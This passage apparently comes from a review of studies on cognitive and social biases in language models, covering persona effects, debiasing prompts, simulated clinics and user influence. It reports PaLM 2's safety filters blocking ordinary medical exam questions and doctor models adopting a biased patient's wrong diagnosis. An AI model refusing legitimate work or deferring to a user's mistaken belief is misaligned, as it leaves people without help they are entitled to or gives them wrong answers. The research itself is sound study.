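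Party labels can also affect accuracy. In the misinformation task of *Mind the (Belief) Gap* (2025), Republican personas gave correct answers less often than Democratic ones in every model except Qwen 2.5. This may be motivated reasoning, or the models could be repeating associations between parties and opinions from their training text. *Before You Poll with LLMs* acknowledges the same ambiguity in its own results.

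Without a persona, models do not seem to reproduce the human pattern of motivated reasoning. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four political experiments on ten models. In one original experiment, people followed their party more closely when told they would have to justify their party affiliation. The researchers ranked the experimental conditions by average opinion and compared the models' rankings with the human ones. No correlation was strong, and the highest was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini in one experiment.

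A model without an assigned party has no obvious side to favour, so this result is not very surprising. It is also incomplete, because 18 of the 40 comparisons between a model and an experiment had too few usable answers. However, Pate and colleagues report that adding demographic details in one experiment did not change their conclusion.

### Telling a model not to be biased

A prompt can also tell a model to avoid a bias, but the gains are often small. When Bini and colleagues asked models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility theory, the share of rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 on belief questions, though the second increase was significant only at the 10% level. The models also described their reasoning as analytical 11.4 points more often on the preference questions, so the instruction changed how they described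 their reasoning more than it changed their answers.

The researchers also tried more detailed advice, adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility, but the combined prompt was ineffective at reducing bias. The models they tested were from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may make better use of such a procedure. But *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites work by Lou and Sun in which anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models despite simpler instructions to ignore the anchor or reason step by step.

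A general warning about bias can increase it. In a study by He and Liu, the models were told: "Be mindful of not being biased by cognitive bias." The warning reduced bias in some cases and increased it in others, depending on the model, the bias and the personality in the prompt. It worked best overall with a conscientious personality, but no personality made it reduce bias in every case.

Huang and colleagues give the clearest picture of which biases respond. They tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B with and without debiasing instructions, such as one to think carefully and rely only on objective facts:

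| Type of bias | Example | Measure | Change with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Picking the first option in a survey | Independence from position | +40.5 points |
| Social | Assuming a stereotype when the facts are unclear | Accuracy | +5.9 points |
| Information processing | Preferring a text because of its place in a pair | Accuracy | −1.1 points |
| Judgement | Anchoring, sunk cost, status quo | Accuracy | −4.4 points |

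The first-option habit may have been easier to correct because a model can judge each option without regard to its place in the list. To correct for an anchor, a model has to estimate what it would have answered without one, and the instruction doesn't help with that. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. It also doesn't fit the third row very well, since preferring a text because of its place in a pair is also an order effect.

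### Checking for overcorrection

A warning can push a model past neutrality, so that it avoids the option a biased person would choose even when that option is good. This overcorrection would change the bias score defined earlier from positive to negative. Several of these studies use measures that don't show the direction of the bias.

For the judgement result in *CogBias*, for example, an answer counts as accurate if it matches the model's own answer to the control. Accuracy therefore falls whether the model moves further towards the anchor or too far away from it. The drop of 4.4 points shows that the instruction did harm on average, but not in which direction it moved the answers.

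The improvement in first-option choices can be checked a little further. Let $f$ be the share of questions on which a model picks the first option. Its independence from position is

$$1 - 2\,|f - 0.5|$$

Without any instruction, the models picked the first option about 78% of the time, which gives a score of 0.44. If they started from there, a gain of 0.405 would bring the score to about 0.85, which means they picked the first option either 58% or 42% of the time. Random choice would give 36.8%, because many questions had more than two options. Both rates are above that, so the models probably still favoured the first option somewhat and had not overcorrected.

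He and Liu measure a personality's effect by comparing the absolute size of the bias with and without the personality, so a change from 0.10 to −0.05 would count as an improvement even though the model had overcorrected. They suggest that overcorrection may explain negative scores such as Llama 3 70B's −0.24 on anchoring. But the model got that score with no personality and no warning, so a debiasing instruction can't have caused it. The model may have contrasted the two students and judged the second more harshly after the first was admitted.

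The writer of a numerical prompt can ask for overcorrection without meaning to. In CoBRA, a prompt for 0% authority bias tells the model never to trust authority figures, whereas an unbiased person would trust them as much as they deserve. Liu and colleagues report that numerical prompts frequently moved answers from strongly biased to strongly reverse-biased. On the authority tests, the lowest setting is therefore wrong for simulating a neutral person, and a middle level is likely to be closer.

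There is only weak evidence that steering removes a bias more precisely than prompting does. When Huang and colleagues subtracted bias directions from the activations of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, the share of biased answers fell by 26% to 32%. Subtracting random directions gave a reduction only 1.6 percentage points smaller. Subtracting the direction for one type of bias also reduced the other types by about as much. Much of the benefit may therefore come from disturbing the model's usual responses, whichever direction is used. Steering against judgement biases also lowered Qwen's scores on 25 tests of general ability by an average of 19 points, while Llama's fell by less than one.

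## When do models refuse a bias instruction or follow it only in part?

The best-documented refusals of bias instructions come from medical role-play. GPT-4 openly refused to act out a gender bias in 25 of 215 simulated consultations, or about 12%. Other responses are harder to classify, because a model can reject the bias and still perform worse, or express it and still reach the right diagnosis. Medicine suits this question because each case has a correct answer. The prompts ask for prejudices, such as distrusting a patient because of race, as well as ordinary errors of judgement.

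### A simulated clinic

*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024) simulates a clinic with language models in four roles. The doctor model is given a short objective, such as evaluating a patient with chest pain, and has 20 turns to ask questions and order tests. The patient model is given the symptoms and medical history but not the diagnosis. A third model supplies the test results, and a moderator compares the doctor's diagnosis with the correct one. The 215 cases came from US medical licensing exam questions.

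The researchers added biases through the system prompts of the doctor and the patient. They list 23 prompts, 12 for doctors and 11 for patients, although the introduction to the 2024 version gives 24. The prompts cover six cognitive biases, including recency and confirmation bias, and seven social biases, including gender, race and religion. For confirmation bias, the doctor's prompt reads, "You are initially confident that the patient has cancer." For racial bias, it describes the doctor as uncomfortable because the patient is of "a particular race" and as distrusting the patient's judgement. Every prompt adds that this affects how the doctor or patient behaves towards the other.

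These instructions are rather loose. None of them tells the doctor to misdiagnose the patient, and the racial bias prompt doesn't name a race. A doctor could suspect cancer, test for it, rule it out and reach the right diagnosis while following the confirmation bias prompt in full.

### Small drops and wide margins

The bias experiments used GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral:

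| Bias instruction | GPT-4 accuracy | Mixtral accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 37% |
| Doctor, cognitive | 50.3% | 29% |
| Patient, cognitive | 48% | 35% |
| Doctor, social | 50.5% | 32.7% (both roles) |
| Patient, social | 51.3% | |

GPT-4's accuracy fell by 1.7 points with a cognitively biased doctor and by 4 points with a cognitively biased patient, and both drops are too small to separate from noise. Schmidgall and colleagues report an uncertainty of about three points for each model's accuracy, which is roughly one standard error, and their 95% confidence interval for GPT-4 without bias runs from 44% to 58%. Accuracy also fell to 48% when the researchers gave an unbiased doctor 25 turns instead of 20.

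Mixtral's eight-point drop is of borderline statistical significance. If we treat the 29% as a single run of 215 dialogues, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points, and the drop narrowly misses significance at the 5% level. But the 29% is an average over five bias prompts. If each prompt had its own independent run of 215 dialogues, the standard error would be about 3.6 points and the drop would be significant. Comparing the results case by case would be a better test.

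### Four responses to a bias instruction

The dialogues contain examples of four different outcomes:

| Outcome | Conversation | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | The model rejects the bias | Unaffected |
| Disavowal | The model rejects the bias | Worse |
| Biased talk only | The model displays the bias | Unaffected |
| Full compliance | The model displays the bias | Worse |

GPT-4's 25 objections to the gender bias instruction are the open refusals. Schmidgall and colleagues give no comparable count for the other biases.

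When its prompt called for racial bias, Mixtral added a disavowal, saying that it did not base its trust in people on their race and that "I will provide the best care I can." Its accuracy still fell under the social bias instructions. The published figures don't separate dialogues with such a note from the rest, so they don't show whether accuracy fell in the dialogues where Mixtral disavowed the bias.

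The clearest example of biased talk with an unchanged diagnosis is a patient played by GPT-4, which was told to be uncomfortable with the doctor's gender. The patient rated its willingness to return at six out of ten, citing its initial discomfort but acknowledging that the doctor had diagnosed the condition accurately. GPT-4 also followed the instruction to play a patient convinced of having cancer. These patients rated their confidence in the doctor 4.7 points lower on a ten-point scale than unbiased patients did.

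Mixtral came closest to fully following the bias instructions. When told to show recency bias, it kept to a recent diagnosis and ignored symptoms that came up later. When told to show racial bias, it tended not to order necessary tests.

### Why accuracy cannot tell them apart

If a model's accuracy doesn't change, it could have refused the bias instruction, ignored it without comment, or followed it in a way that didn't affect its accuracy. Schmidgall and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have lost so little accuracy because its training made it superficially "overly-aligned" to human values, which led it to reject bias instructions. But open refusals at the rate they counted can't explain much of the result. If following an instruction lowered accuracy by eight points and refusing it had no effect, a model that refused in 12% of dialogues should still lose about seven points. GPT-4 must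 usually have ignored the instruction without saying so, or followed it in ways that barely affected its accuracy.

When GPT-4 played a patient, the social bias prompts strongly affected the ratings it gave its doctors, which also suggests that it does not always refuse to act out bias. It may be more willing to play a prejudiced patient than a prejudiced doctor, or the ratings may be a more sensitive measure.

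Refusal can look like compliance because both can lower accuracy. When a model playing a doctor objects to its role and never gives a diagnosis, it gets the case wrong. Refusals of this kind in 8% of dialogues would lower accuracy from 52% to about 48%, even if the model ignored the bias in all the others.

For the cognitive bias prompts, a more direct measure would be the share of patients the doctor diagnoses with cancer, with and without the instruction. Nearly all of these prompts push towards cancer, so this would show whether the doctor moved in the intended direction. It would also avoid a problem with accuracy, which can't fall in cases the doctor would have got wrong anyway.

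Reading the dialogues helps show whether a model followed a bias instruction, but this also requires a comparison with dialogues generated without one. Three physicians rated 20 of the clinic's dialogues for realism, and one of their complaints was that the doctor focused too much on a particular diagnosis. If doctors do this without a bias instruction, the same behaviour in a biased dialogue is only weak evidence that the model followed the instruction.

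### A misleading cue instead of an order

An earlier test, BiasMedQA, put a misleading sentence into each question and did not instruct the model to be biased. Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models*, took 1,273 multiple-choice questions from the medical licensing exam and added one of seven sentences to each, always pointing to a wrong answer. The sentence testing false consensus, for example, stated that most of the doctor's colleagues believed the wrong answer was correct.

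This mostly measures spontaneous bias, but the sentence for confirmation bias tells the model that it is initially confident in the wrong answer, which assigns it a belief much as *AgentClinic* does.

Five of the seven biases also appear among the cognitive biases of the doctors in the simulated clinic, so we can compare the two designs. These are average accuracies over those five:

| | Cue in the question | Order in the system prompt |
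|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 72.7% to 66.7% | 52% to 50.3% |
| Mixtral | 51.8% to 44.0% | 37% to 29% |

GPT-4's accuracy fell by six points with the cue in BiasMedQA and by less than two when the simulated clinic's prompts told it to be biased. Mixtral's fell by about eight points in both tests. This is what we would expect if GPT-4 resisted instructions to be biased but was still open to suggestion. However, the suggested answer was also more plausible in BiasMedQA, where it was one of the options and usually a reasonable candidate. The clinic's prompts suggested cancer whatever the symptoms were. The clinic also let the models playing doctors collect more evidence before deciding.

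Newer models can still be vulnerable to these cues. *HALF* (2025) repeated the test and found that o4-mini's accuracy dropped by an average of only 1.9 points from 92.5% on the unmodified questions. But GPT-4.1 lost 9.8 points on status quo bias, and DeepSeek-V3 lost 25 points when the cue stated that doctors most often made the wrong diagnosis.

BiasMedQA also shows that a refusal may have nothing to do with bias. Google's PaLM 2 failed to answer 26.6% of the questions that had no misleading cue. When the researchers added worked examples intended to reduce bias, the rate rose to 94.4% with one example and 99.5% with two. The rates were similar for questions with a cue. Safety filters had blocked the requests as medical advice. The researchers left unanswered questions out of most accuracy figures instead of counting them as mistakes.

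### A refusal does not show that the bias is absent

Schmidgall and colleagues warn that GPT-4 may reject an instruction to show a bias and still have that bias. The model can recognise and reject an explicit order, but a misleading cue or a patient's background may influence its answer without giving it a request to refuse. The comparison above fits this warning. The same version of GPT-4 barely changed when ordered to show false consensus and similar biases, but it lost ten points when a sentence in the question reported what colleagues believed.

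*FairCoder* (2025), which tests bias through coding tasks about decisions such as judging people's traits, treats a high refusal rate as a sign of fairness. QwenCoder refused 86% of the time when the task linked race to leadership. Those refusals prevent biased answers, but the model could still strongly favour one race in the remaining 14% of cases, or show racial bias in a task that never mentions race openly.

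Measuring the bias in completed work is a better way to find out. *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)* (2026) did this for racial bias in five models, using invented patient cases and rankings of possible diagnoses. GPT-4.1 deviated least on the patient cases, while DeepSeek-V3 performed best on the rankings, so a good result on one task may not carry over to another.

When Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues (2026) published the clinic study in *npj Digital Medicine*, they added that a model sometimes noticed a patient's biased framing and said it would disregard it. They call this "bias-rejection" and argue that a single score for susceptibility is not enough. Rejecting a patient's bias is different from refusing an instruction to act biased, so the two should be counted separately.

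### GPT-4.1 as a biased doctor

A 2025 follow-up found much larger drops in accuracy. Hassan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Cognitive and Implicit Biases in Multi-Agent Medical Systems for Clinical Diagnoses*, used GPT-4.1 for every role and added a specialist whom the doctor could consult. They gave the doctor one of 22 cognitive or 11 social bias prompts, each introduced by the word "IMPORTANT". Each condition covered 25 exam cases and 25 harder cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*:

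| Doctor's instruction | Exam cases | Journal cases |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 80% | 52% |
| Cognitive, average of 22 | 67% | 40% |
| Social, average of 11 | 67% | 39% |

All 33 prompts lowered accuracy on both sets of cases. This evidence is weaker than it looks because all the comparisons for a given set depend on the same baseline of 25 cases, where each case is worth four percentage points. If GPT-4.1 did unusually well in that baseline by chance, every bias would look harmful. A later study with a similar clinic and the same model, described below, found 58% accuracy over all 214 exam cases. The 80% baseline accuracy may therefore reflect an easy sample, and if the biased doctors saw other cases, the difference in cases could account for some of the apparent damage.

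The experiment also had no neutral instruction. Adding any sentence marked "IMPORTANT" might distract the doctor, especially if the sentence doesn't fit the case. For instance, the anchoring prompt includes the claim that the patient mentioned chest pain early, whether or not the patient has chest pain.

The other measurements suggest that GPT-4.1 followed some instructions only in part. The prompt for premature closure, or settling on a diagnosis too soon, tells the doctor that it has decided on cancer and "stopped considering other possibilities". This prompt caused the largest drop in accuracy on the exam cases, from 80% to 48%, but the average number of diagnoses under discussion rose slightly, from 5.9 to 6.2. The specialist, who had no bias instruction, may have raised some of those diagnoses, so the increase does not prove that the doctor disobeyed. The overconfidence prompt describes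 a doctor who is certain without ordering more tests. Accuracy on the exam cases fell by 24 points, but the doctor ordered nearly as many tests as before, 0.44 per case, down from 0.48.

Some of the published dialogues also display a different bias from the one in the prompt. In the supplement to Hassan and colleagues' study, the recency prompt is about a cancer diagnosis, but the doctor in the example dialogue recalls a case of viral myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. The racial bias prompt asked for discomfort and distrust, but the doctor in that example suspects sickle cell disease because the patient is Black and then decides against more tests. Considering sickle cell disease can be reasonable, since it is more common among people of African descent, but skipping the tests is not. The model may have acted out a familiar version of the bias instead of the one the prompt described.

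### A biased adviser

In *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (September 2026), Liu, Mehta and colleagues gave the bias instruction to an adviser instead of the doctor. This adviser, called a "priming agent", was a model standing in for a human who offers suggestions. GPT-4.1 again played every role, and no real people took part.

The researchers first ran all 214 exam cases without an adviser and recorded the doctor's best diagnosis after each turn. They used a score for similarity in meaning to find the turns at which the diagnosis changed most, and called the most abrupt 10% "fault points". In the main experiments, the adviser spoke at one of these points, suggesting either a correct or an incorrect area of medicine, with or without reasons.

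For the bias test, the adviser had to make an incorrect suggestion and support it with reasoning that showed one of nine cognitive biases. The prompts came from Hassan and colleagues' study. The doctor received no order to be biased. These are the results for 50 cases:

| Advice to the doctor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Correct, with reasons | 60% |
| Incorrect, with reasons | 48% |
| Incorrect, with biased reasons | 44% to 52%, depending on the bias |

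Accuracy averaged 47.8% across the nine biases, almost the same as the baseline with incorrect advice alone, so adding a bias made no detectable difference. The lowest result, 44% for overconfidence, is three cases below the baseline, which is well within the noise for 50 cases.

In the published example, at least, the adviser followed its instruction to be overconfident. It recommended considering a muscle disease and appealed to its own experience. The doctor's response varied between cases. In one, an adviser wrongly suggested viral encephalitis, an infection of the brain. The doctor briefly considered it, then returned to the patient's medication and favoured the correct diagnosis. In another, the doctor ignored three suggestions of diabetes in a patient with rectal bleeding. In a third, an adviser with confirmation bias suggested an abdominal tumour in a baby, and the doctor pursued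 it and missed Hirschsprung disease, a bowel disorder.

Liu, Mehta and colleagues suggest that the difference came from how plausible the advice was. This would also help explain why GPT-4 lost so little accuracy in the original clinic, where the prompts suggested cancer whatever the symptoms.

### Do models refuse social biases more often than cognitive ones?

Models probably refuse instructions to show a social bias, such as racism, more often than instructions to show a cognitive bias, such as anchoring, but none of these medical studies compares the refusal rates directly. *AgentClinic* gives a refusal count only for gender bias, and Hassan and colleagues give none. Their accuracy figures show no clear difference between the two types and, for the reasons above, couldn't establish a difference in refusals. On the exam cases, the racial bias prompt lowered accuracy by 24 points and the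 anchoring prompt by four, a difference of five cases out of 25. The larger drop suggests that GPT-4.1 didn't simply refuse to act out racism.

Models may refuse instructions to show a cognitive bias less often than instructions to show prejudice, but the evidence is indirect. GPT-4.1 always followed the instruction to be biased in one version of Pilli and Nallur's investment problem. GPT-4 had a 12% refusal rate for gender bias, but it is an older model and was given a different task. A difference would make sense, since developers train models to avoid prejudice, and an instruction to lean on first impressions looks much less harmful.

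In research on requests with social content, refusals depend heavily on which group the request concerns. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B for discriminatory texts about different groups. One response was an outright refusal to argue that Pakistanis are unworthy of education and healthcare. Another, about keeping Canadians out of important technology jobs, included a disclaimer of any intent to perpetuate stereotypes, similar to Mixtral's disavowal. The researchers classed this response as a partial refusal.

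Refusal rates also vary with the persona. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B refused political questions 34.6% of the time for conservative personas and 21.2% for liberal ones. It refused 43% of the time for Indigenous personas, compared with 25% to 31% for the other racial groups. A medical experiment that includes only one kind of patient could therefore give a misleading refusal rate for racial bias in general.

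Differences in how often models refuse under different personas may be shrinking. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, tested 15 personas on 16 models and found that personas affected refusals less in more capable models. Their tasks were harmless, such as judging whether a text was polite, so the result may not extend to instructions to discriminate.

A single attempt can also make a model's refusal look firmer than it is. In *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025), refusal rates in all four models fell as the researchers repeated identical prompts. To compare social and cognitive bias instructions directly, researchers would need to give the same model both kinds of instruction on the same cases, several times each, and count refusals and disavowals separately from mistakes.

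## Does describing or displaying a bias have the same effect as ordering it?

Describing or displaying a bias can change a model's choices, but not in the same way as ordering it. Models readily adopt a specific choice or opinion that a prompt attributes to someone, but they are much less likely to pick up a general habit of reasoning from a user who displays it. Few users would order a chatbot to be biased, but many mention what other people do or argue for something they already believe, so these indirect effects probably matter more in everyday use.

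### Copying a preference between equal currencies

Yechiam and Tarabeih tested the effect of describing a bias in four studies released in August 2026. They used GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, both from 2024, and ran 100 separate sessions with each model in every condition. The first two studies used the choice described earlier, between a lottery for 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas and a sure 10, 8 or 5 units of one of these equally valuable currencies.

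With the smaller amounts, a model has to give up value to copy people. A sure 10 Tenits is worth as much as the lottery, so a model that favours Tenits loses nothing by taking it, but a sure 5 Tenits is worth only half as much. Each model also faced the same choices with sure amounts in Tanas, which helps to separate a preference for Tenits from caution.

In the first study, people gave up money to get their favourite currency, for example by preferring 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. That preference changed the model's choice in 37.5% of sessions when the sure amount was 10, and in 17.0% when it was 5. The cost reduced the copying but did not eliminate it.

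In the second study, people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, as anyone would if the currencies were equal. Both models still favoured Tenits about as strongly as in the first study. In every session, GPT-4o's explanations treated such choices as a sign that people preferred Tenits. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that models copy behaviour superficially without working out what it implies.

However, the prompt gave the models another reason to draw this inference, because it also stated that people "tend to treat them differently". Let $v$ be the value people place on one Tenit, measured in Tanas. One of the reported choices was 413 Tenits over 407 Tanas, which implies

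$$v > \frac{407}{413} \approx 0.985$$

If people treat the currencies differently, $v$ isn't exactly 1, so it must lie either in the narrow range between 0.985 and 1 or above 1. A careful reader would probably guess that people like Tenits more, as GPT-4o did. The second study is therefore weaker evidence of faulty logic than it seems. It is still good evidence of copying, since GPT-4o was asked for its own preferences and told that the currencies were objectively equal.

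### Measuring loss aversion with coin tosses

The other two studies measured loss aversion with λ (lambda), the ratio of the weight a person gives a loss to the weight they give a gain of the same size. A λ of 1 means equal weight, and a λ of 2 means that losing $10 hurts as much as winning $20 pleases.

To estimate it, Yechiam and Tarabeih offered the models a series of coin tosses. Each one paid $6 for tails and cost some amount for heads, starting at $2 and rising in steps of a dollar. They then calculated

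$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{6}{\text{smallest loss rejected}} + \frac{6}{\text{largest loss accepted}}\right)$$

Suppose a model accepts the bet with a $4 loss and rejects the one with a $5 loss. Accepting the first implies a λ of at most 6/4, or 1.5, and rejecting the second implies a λ of at least 6/5, or 1.2. The estimate is the midpoint, 1.35.

The scale is coarse because losses change in whole-dollar steps. A model that chooses only by average payout accepts a $5 loss and rejects a $7 loss, but at $6 accepting and rejecting have the same average payout. Its estimated λ is 1.10 if it rejects the $6 loss and 0.93 if it accepts it. An estimate between those values is therefore consistent with no loss aversion.

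In the third study, the models read about a fictitious experiment with six of these bets before choosing for themselves. In one version, most people were loss averse and rejected every bet with a loss of $4 or more. In the other, most people were gain seeking and accepted losses of up to $6. The experiment had either 10,583 participants or 43.

| Model | Loss-averse people, large / small sample | Gain-seeking people, large / small sample |
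|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.26 / 1.22 | 1.07 / 1.07 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.74 / 1.74 | 0.94 / 0.93 |

Qwen copied the majority almost exactly. Someone who accepts a bet with a $3 loss but rejects one with a $4 loss has a λ of 1.75, and someone who accepts a $6 loss but rejects a $7 loss has a λ of 0.93. GPT-4o moved only part of the way towards the loss-averse majority. It changed most clearly on the bet with a $5 loss, where copying the majority meant rejecting a bet worth 50 cents on average.

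Sample size made no significant difference. Yechiam and Tarabeih take this as another sign of shallow copying, since small samples are less reliable. But about 40% accepted the bet with a $5 loss in the loss-averse version, compared with about 80% in the gain-seeking version, and chance would rarely produce such a large gap even with 43 people. A fairer test of statistical judgement would use a weaker majority or a smaller sample.

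The copying decreased when Yechiam and Tarabeih reran the coin-toss task with GPT-4o giving all its answers together instead of one at a time. The reports then affected its choice only on the bet with an equal gain and loss, where both options have the same average payoff. Seeing the whole list may have made it easier for the model to apply one rule consistently, which also reduces some biases in people.

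### Scientific papers as prompts

The fourth study replaced the fictitious experiment with real research. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average λ of 1.955. A 2025 reanalysis of the same data, which Yechiam co-wrote, found a λ of 1.07 for bets with equal-sized gains and losses. The models read the abstract of one of these papers, the abstract of a third paper that reported a λ of 1.31, or no abstract. They then chose from nine bets, with losses of up to $10.

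| What the model read | λ in the paper | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract reporting strong loss aversion | 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| Abstract reporting almost none | 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| No paper | | 1.09 | Slightly gain seeking |

GPT-4o accepted about twice as many bets after reading an abstract that reported almost no loss aversion as after reading one that reported strong loss aversion. When it read neither, its loss-aversion coefficient (λ) was 1.09, almost exactly what a model with no loss aversion would get if it rejected the bet with equal potential gain and loss. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that research on a bias can become a self-fulfilling prophecy when models read it.

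But the prompt with the abstract also told the model to use only the information provided. A model that follows this instruction has little to base its choices on except the abstract's finding that losses count nearly twice as much as gains, so it may simply be obeying an order to imitate the people in the paper. GPT-4o's answers fit this explanation well. Someone with a λ of exactly 1.955 would accept a $3 loss, which feels like $5.87, and reject a $4 loss, which feels like $7.82. That person would score 1.75 on the study's scale, and GPT-4o scored 1.79.

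The condition without a paper did not include this instruction, so the rise from 1.09 to 1.79 combines the effects of the abstract and the instruction. The first three studies don't have this problem because none of them restricted the model to the supplied information. For GPT-4o, the best evidence for the effect of describing a bias without ordering it is therefore the much smaller rise in the coin-toss study, to 1.22 or 1.26.

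It is also doubtful that the models copied something they knew to be a bias. Yechiam and Tarabeih argue that they did, because the papers present loss aversion as a bias. But the abstract by Brown and colleagues describes loss aversion as a widely used concept in behavioural economics and reports its average size, without calling it a bias or an error. The full paper uses the word "disproportionate", and GPT-4o's λ was lower, at 1.52, when it read the full text instead of the abstract. The more critical wording may have weakened the effect, or the reported average may have had less influence in a much longer text.

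### Users who reason in a biased way

A user can also display a bias without describing it or asking for it. Weerasekara and colleagues, also in August 2026, tested this with nine biases from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, including anchoring, framing and loss aversion. They had a language model write 24,300 user messages, each displaying one bias, and paired messages displaying each bias with tests of all nine, so a message displaying loss aversion might come before a test of anchoring.

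Three other models checked that each message sounded natural and mainly displayed the intended bias. Their agreement was only moderate, and no people checked the messages.

As described earlier, the experiment also had a neutral message and a condition with no message. These split the total change in the bias score $m$ into the effect of having any message and the effect of the bias in it:

$$\underbrace{|m_{\text{biased}}| - |m_{\text{none}}|}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{|m_{\text{neutral}}| - |m_{\text{none}}|}_{\text{presence effect}} + \underbrace{|m_{\text{biased}}| - |m_{\text{neutral}}|}_{\text{content effect}}$$

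These are the averages for the eight models, all from 2024:

| Model | No message | Neutral | Biased | Presence effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 | +0.086 | −0.035 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.424 | 0.485 | 0.446 | +0.061 | −0.039 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.342 | 0.400 | 0.372 | +0.058 | −0.028 |
| Phi-4 | 0.437 | 0.488 | 0.470 | +0.052 | −0.018 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.367 | 0.414 | 0.407 | +0.046 | −0.007 |
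| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.467 | +0.025 | +0.009 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 | +0.019 | −0.020 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 | −0.101 | +0.037 |

Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.350 with no message, 0.401 after a biased message, and higher still after a neutral one. The biased content therefore lowered the score relative to a neutral message, but without that comparison, the user's bias would have seemed to spread to the model. Compared with a neutral message, biased content significantly lowered the score in five models and significantly raised it only in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The small changes in Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3 could be due to chance.

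Models generally did not adopt the particular bias a user displayed either. If they had, a message displaying anchoring would have increased anchoring more than it increased other biases. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average content effect was −0.020 when the user's bias matched the one in the test and −0.026 when it didn't, a difference well within the noise. The other models gave similar results.

The planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long something will take or what it will cost, was a partial exception. It consistently rose after biased messages of every kind, but in seven of the eight models, messages displaying the planning fallacy raised it more than the other biased messages did. With nine kinds of message, the matching kind would have the largest effect by chance about one time in nine, so the result for any single model is weak evidence. The same result in seven of eight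 models is much stronger evidence, although the models all read the same messages, so their results are not fully independent.

Weerasekara and colleagues suggest that the model resists a bias when it is blatant in the user's message, whereas an optimistic schedule looks harmless and goes unnoticed. They did not test this explanation, for example by comparing blatant and subtle messages about the same bias.

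The scores also warrant some caution. The researchers averaged absolute values, so a model that scored 0.4 in half of the scenarios and −0.4 in the other half would get 0.4 overall, despite having no consistent bias. A neutral message that only made answers more erratic could therefore appear to increase bias. The study also describes the score in two incompatible ways. In the main text, the score compares a control with a treatment, while in the appendix, each answer gets 0, 0.5 or 1 according to how biased it is.

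### Users who suggest an answer

Users have a much clearer effect when they favour a particular answer. In *Exploring Cognitive Bias Impact, Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Gutiérrez-Mandingorra, Heras and colleagues added a sentence to each of 937 yes/no questions, attributing a wrong answer to the user, a recent news article or everyone else. Across five models, including GPT-4o, accuracy fell most when the user claimed to believe the wrong answer. The drops were generally larger when the user made the suggestion after the model had answered.

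*User Influence and Model Vulnerability* (Belcheva and Ermakova, 2026) found a similar pattern with 790 questions about common misconceptions. Authority, recent information and the user's own belief changed accuracy most, while the order of the answers had smaller, inconsistent effects.

These results are compatible with those of Weerasekara and colleagues if models respond mainly to the answer a user favours and much less to how the user reasons. A user who shows a general tendency to anchor gives the model no specific answer to agree with, unlike a user who claims that the answer is "yes". Nobody has tested this explanation by varying the user's favoured answer and reasoning separately.

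Warnings about the bias restored much of the lost accuracy in the yes/no experiment, and sometimes raised accuracy above its level on the original questions. Gutiérrez-Mandingorra and colleagues attribute this to more reflective reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the warnings led models to reject the suggested answer and pick the opposite, which was always correct because the suggestion was always wrong. Testing the same warnings on suggestions that were sometimes right would show how much of the gain came from better reasoning.

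### Patients who have already diagnosed themselves

The effect can be very large when a user keeps defending a wrong answer. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, June 2026) simulated patients who had already settled on a diagnosis, using 1,273 multiple-choice cases from the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o mini played the patient, and six model setups, one also using GPT-4o mini, played the doctor.

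The doctor model talked with a patient for three rounds, then chose one of four options. An ordinary patient described the case fully and neutrally, while a biased patient believed in one of the wrong options, stressed the symptoms that fitted it and played down the rest. The patient was instructed to be biased, and the experiment tested how much this affected the doctor's choice.

| Doctor model | Accuracy, ordinary patient | Accuracy, biased patient | Drop in points | Drop when o1-mini made the diagnosis |
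|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 39.0 | 14.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 22.0 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 19.5 | 11.2 |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 7.0 | 5.5 |

With biased patients, GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than random guessing, but it chose the patient's own diagnosis in 81.0% of its errors, or about 61% of all consultations. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in 46.7% of its errors, or about 16% of consultations.

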